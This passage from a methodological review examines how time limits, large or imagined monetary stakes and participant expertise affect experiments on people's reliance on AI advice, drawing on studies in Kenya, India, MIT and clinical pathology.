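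The time limit creates a different problem, because many high-stakes decisions are made slowly. Judges adjourn before sentencing, lenders take days over a mortgage, and patients can often ask for a second opinion before an operation. A 30-second limit may fairly imitate an emergency or an overloaded department, and according to Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure is pervasive in routine pathology. But when people would normally take a day or more to decide, the limit removes steps that make the decision safer, such as consulting a colleague or ordering another test.

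The students in Nairobi had up to 100 minutes for a session that lasted about an hour, and none of them used all of it. They spent an average of 72 seconds longer on each question when the bonus was very large. A short time limit would have prevented this response. An experimenter who combines a short time limit with a bonus is therefore simulating urgent decisions, and shouldn't describe the results as applying to high-stakes decisions in general.

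### Very large sums

Enke and colleagues ran their experiment in Nairobi because a research budget can fund much larger stakes there. All 1,236 students first answered two questions for flat pay. They then answered two questions of another kind, one of which could earn them a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings ($1.30 or $130). The larger bonus was slightly more than the median student's monthly income. Adjusted for the difference in average income between Kenya and the United States, the bonuses were worth about $23.50 and $2,350.

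The questions tested four well-known errors:

- *Base-rate neglect*: estimating the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer while ignoring how rare the disease is.
- *Faulty conditional reasoning*: choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with an even number is green on the other side".
- *Trusting a first impression*: answering 10 when a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5.)
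- *Anchoring*: letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, such as how many minutes light takes to reach Jupiter.

The base-rate and card problems each came in an abstract version and a more familiar one. In the familiar card problem, for example, participants checked whether the customers in a bar were old enough to drink alcohol. The table compares the very large bonus with the ordinary one:

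| Task | Correct with the ordinary bonus | Change with the very large bonus | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-impression questions | 38% | +10 points | 35% |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −3 points | 47% |
| Base rates, familiar | 25% | +8 points | 52% |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | −5 points | 30% |
| Cards, familiar | 59% | +3 points | 28% |

Only the improvement on the first-impression questions was statistically significant, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing six tasks. On the anchoring questions, students took 24% longer, but the irrelevant number influenced their estimates just as strongly. The sample was large enough to rule out gains of more than about 4 points on the abstract problems, but the true gain on the familiar base-rate problem could be as high as 18 points.

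Most of these students apparently didn't know the right method, and more time didn't help them find it. An extra minute on a question was associated with a rise of only about one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer. The 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students asked to predict the results had expected larger gains. On average, they forecast a 25% improvement from flat pay to the ordinary bonus and another 25% from the ordinary bonus to the very large one.

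This is good news for experimenters with small budgets who want to measure how often people make a certain kind of mistake. But small bonuses may not put much pressure on participants. Students took almost exactly as long with the ordinary bonus as with flat pay, even though that bonus was worth more to them than the bonuses in most studies of AI advice are worth to American participants. Flat pay always came first, so practice may have hidden some of the difference.

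Ariely and colleagues got a more troubling result with 87 residents of a rural town in India. Each person played six games that required memory, physical skill or creativity. The most they could earn per game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on their group. A good performance paid half that amount, and a very good one paid all of it. Average spending in rural India was 495 rupees per person per month, so someone in the 400-rupee group who did very well in every game would have earned nearly five months' spending.

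| Maximum per game | Share of possible earnings | Games with a very good performance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rupees | 35.4% | 25.6% |
| 40 rupees | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| 400 rupees | 19.5% | 6.3% |

Raising the stakes from 4 to 40 rupees made no clear difference, but raising them to 400 cut the share of possible earnings that participants earned almost in half. An experimenter who had tested only the two lower amounts would have concluded that stakes don't matter.

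One of the games paid players the full amount for fitting nine metal pieces into a frame within two minutes, or half for doing it within four. A quarter of the lowest-paid group and a third of the middle group finished within two minutes, but nobody in the highest-paid group did. The game had no version without a deadline, so the experiment can't show whether the deadline made the large payment more harmful.

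With about 29 people in each group, earnings fell by a statistically significant amount in only three of the six games, and they did not fall consistently in a ball-throwing game. The participants had an average of 5.6 years of schooling and might have found the games strange. To address these doubts, Ariely and colleagues gave 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) four minutes for each of two simple tasks, with up to $30 or up to $300 at stake per task. The higher pay made the students press two keys faster, but they earned a smaller share of the available money when finding pairs of numbers that added up to 10 (p = 0.014).

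Very large sums therefore hurt performance in India and at MIT but not clearly in Nairobi. The Nairobi students had plenty of time and could reconsider their answers, whereas the Indian villagers and MIT students had to perform within a few minutes or a fixed number of attempts. Large stakes may hurt performance more when people can't slow down. If so, experiments that combine a time limit with small sums would miss the situation in which large stakes do the most harm. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies also differed in tasks and participants, and none of them involved advice.

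### Asking people to imagine high stakes

Imagined stakes require no payments and can be as serious as the experimenter likes. In *Navigating uncertainty*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2024) report four studies with almost 4,000 consumers, which found that people were more reluctant to rely on AI agents for advice when more was at stake. They attribute this to self-threat, the feeling that a situation endangers how people see themselves. Similarly, in an experiment reported in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, participants avoided the algorithm more often when the consequences described to them were more serious, which reduced their chance of success.

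These findings seem to contradict the claim that simulated high stakes make people rely more on AI. But a consumer who is reluctant to use AI for a medical decision may want a human expert, whereas a participant in a judge-adviser experiment can only choose between the AI's answer and their own. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes two relevant studies. In the first, participants preferred humans more strongly for advice about health than about money because they were more likely to follow a human expert about health, not because they were less likely to follow an AI.

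Stories about different subjects differ in more than their stakes. People may think that AI is worse at medicine than at retail advice, or that medicine needs a personal touch. It is better to keep the subject the same and change only the severity. Johnson varied the severity of an invented disease, but he raised the money at the same time.

Whether people can imagine their own reaction to high stakes is a further question, and Gneezy and colleagues tested it directly. In one problem, 955 participants in Kenya chose between a certain amount and a gamble with an 89% chance of the same amount, a 10% chance of five times as much and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, they chose between an 11% chance of the basic amount and a 10% chance of five times as much. The basic amount was 100 shillings (about 80 cents) in the low-stakes groups and 10,000 (about $80) in the high-stakes groups. The table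 shows how often people made the safer choice:

| Stakes | Certain amount against a gamble | Two gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Small, imagined | 27.5% | 10.6% |
| Small, real | 14.8% | 5.1% |
| Large, imagined | 47.8% | 17.0% |
| Large, real | 56.0% | 31.8% |

Imagined large stakes were a better guide than real small stakes to how cautious people would be when large stakes were real. In both problems, the share of people choosing the safer option was clearly higher with imagined large stakes than with real small ones, but lower than with real large ones. When choosing between two gambles, people underestimated how careful they would be, with 17% choosing the safer option when the large stakes were imagined and 32% when they were real.

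The researchers were mainly interested in the gap between the two problems, because standard economic theory predicts none. The gap was 24 points for real large stakes, 31 for imagined large stakes and 10 for real small stakes. The imagined-stakes gap was again closer than the small-stakes gap to the one for real large stakes, but the difference in closeness could easily be due to chance (p = 0.533).

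An influential 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury found something different. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, a review of research practice in experimental economics, reports that people became more cautious when Holt and Laury multiplied real payoffs by 20, 50 or 90, but hardly changed when the multiplied payoffs were imaginary. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* cites the same results as evidence that neither imagined choices nor small real payoffs predict decisions about large sums well. Holt and Laury asked for a series of choices between gambles, which Gneezy considers confusing for many participants, while the Kenyan participants faced one or two choices. This difference in tasks may explain part of the disagreement.

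Gneezy and colleagues recommend that researchers who can't afford large stakes run pilots with both small real stakes and large imagined ones, and investigate any difference. In a study of AI advice, two groups would get the same cases and the same AI, but one would face a small deduction and the other would read a story with serious stakes. If the deduction lowered RSR and the story raised it, researchers couldn't safely use either result to predict what would happen in a hospital.

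### From crowd workers to professionals

Haduong and Smith (2024) describe crowd workers as having "inherently low performance pressure". This makes them convenient for testing whether added pressure has an effect, but a poor substitute for professionals who decide under pressure every day. Those professionals also know more about the task, have habits for coping with time pressure, and may have seen an AI system fail.

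Experienced people seem to defer less to computer advice. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those with more confidence in their unaided judgments. The paper cites a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a computer disagreed. If these patterns hold generally, experiments with lay participants will overstate how much specialists follow AI advice. However, both studies' findings are correlations, and the pathology sample was small.

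Trained professionals also take advice. Pálfi and colleagues found that general practitioners moved their estimates of cancer risk an average of 54% of the way towards an AI's, while people in advice experiments typically move about 30%. This may have been reasonable, since such risks are hard to estimate and the algorithm may have been accurate. But a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera found that wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%.

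None of these figures comes from professionals and laypeople doing the same task under the same pressure. That comparison is hard to arrange because laypeople can't read pathology slides and pathologists have no special skill with hotel reviews. Rosbach and colleagues say that studies of such biases among medical experts are scarce. Researchers could recruit medical students, junior doctors and specialists to read the same set of scans, and randomly assign a time limit and a deduction within each group. If the effect of pressure shrank steadily with training, the effect measured in crowd workers would be an upper limit on the effect in specialists.

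Even trained, experienced professionals don't face real stakes in an experiment. A pathologist who estimates tumour cells in a web experiment knows that no patient is waiting for the result. To test whether doctors behave the same way at work, a hospital could have its software record each doctor's first opinion before showing the AI's, both in routine practice and in a simulated session with similar cases. Researchers could then compare each doctor's RAIR and RSR in the two settings. They would have to wait for the correct diagnoses, and some would never be known.

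### The case for small stakes

The main advantage of the simulation is that it isolates causes. Urgent cases in a hospital often also involve sicker patients and a night shift. If doctors followed the AI more often in those cases, researchers couldn't tell whether the reason was haste, difficulty or fatigue. In an experiment, they can randomly assign a time limit to the same set of images, which separates the effect of haste from the other two.

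Simulating high stakes is also cheaper than using real ones. Enke and colleagues paid the 600 students in the high-stakes group an average bonus of about 3,400 shillings each, or roughly $20,000 in total. Bonuses of the same value relative to American incomes would have cost around $370,000. Haduong and Smith's 2024 scheme, with at most $3 per person, would cost at most $1,800 for 600 people. Small sums also avoid an ethical problem with real high stakes, which loss framing would make worse because experimenters would have to give people a month's income and take it back when they made mistakes.

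Gneezy, who co-wrote the Kenyan and Indian studies, argues more generally that incentives are more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction, so modest or imagined stakes may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know the direction. On this view, an experiment could show that haste makes people skip an AI's explanation, even if the effect in a clinic were half or twice as large.

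His own data show how far this can be trusted. The gap between the two Kenyan gambling problems went in the same direction at every level of stakes. But 85% of people rejected the certain amount when the real stakes were small, and most took it when they were large. In India, no effect was visible at low and medium pay, but there was a sharp decline at high pay.

The defence is strongest for findings about how people decide, such as whether they read the explanation or how long they spend checking, because researchers can observe these steps directly and look for the same steps at work. It is weaker for total reliance, which depends on opposing tendencies. A deduction makes people more careful but may also make them doubt themselves, and larger stakes could strengthen one tendency more than the other. A team that finds a clear effect on reliance with small sums could repeat only the two most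 informative conditions with a month's income at stake, in a country where it can afford to, and check whether the effect has the same direction.
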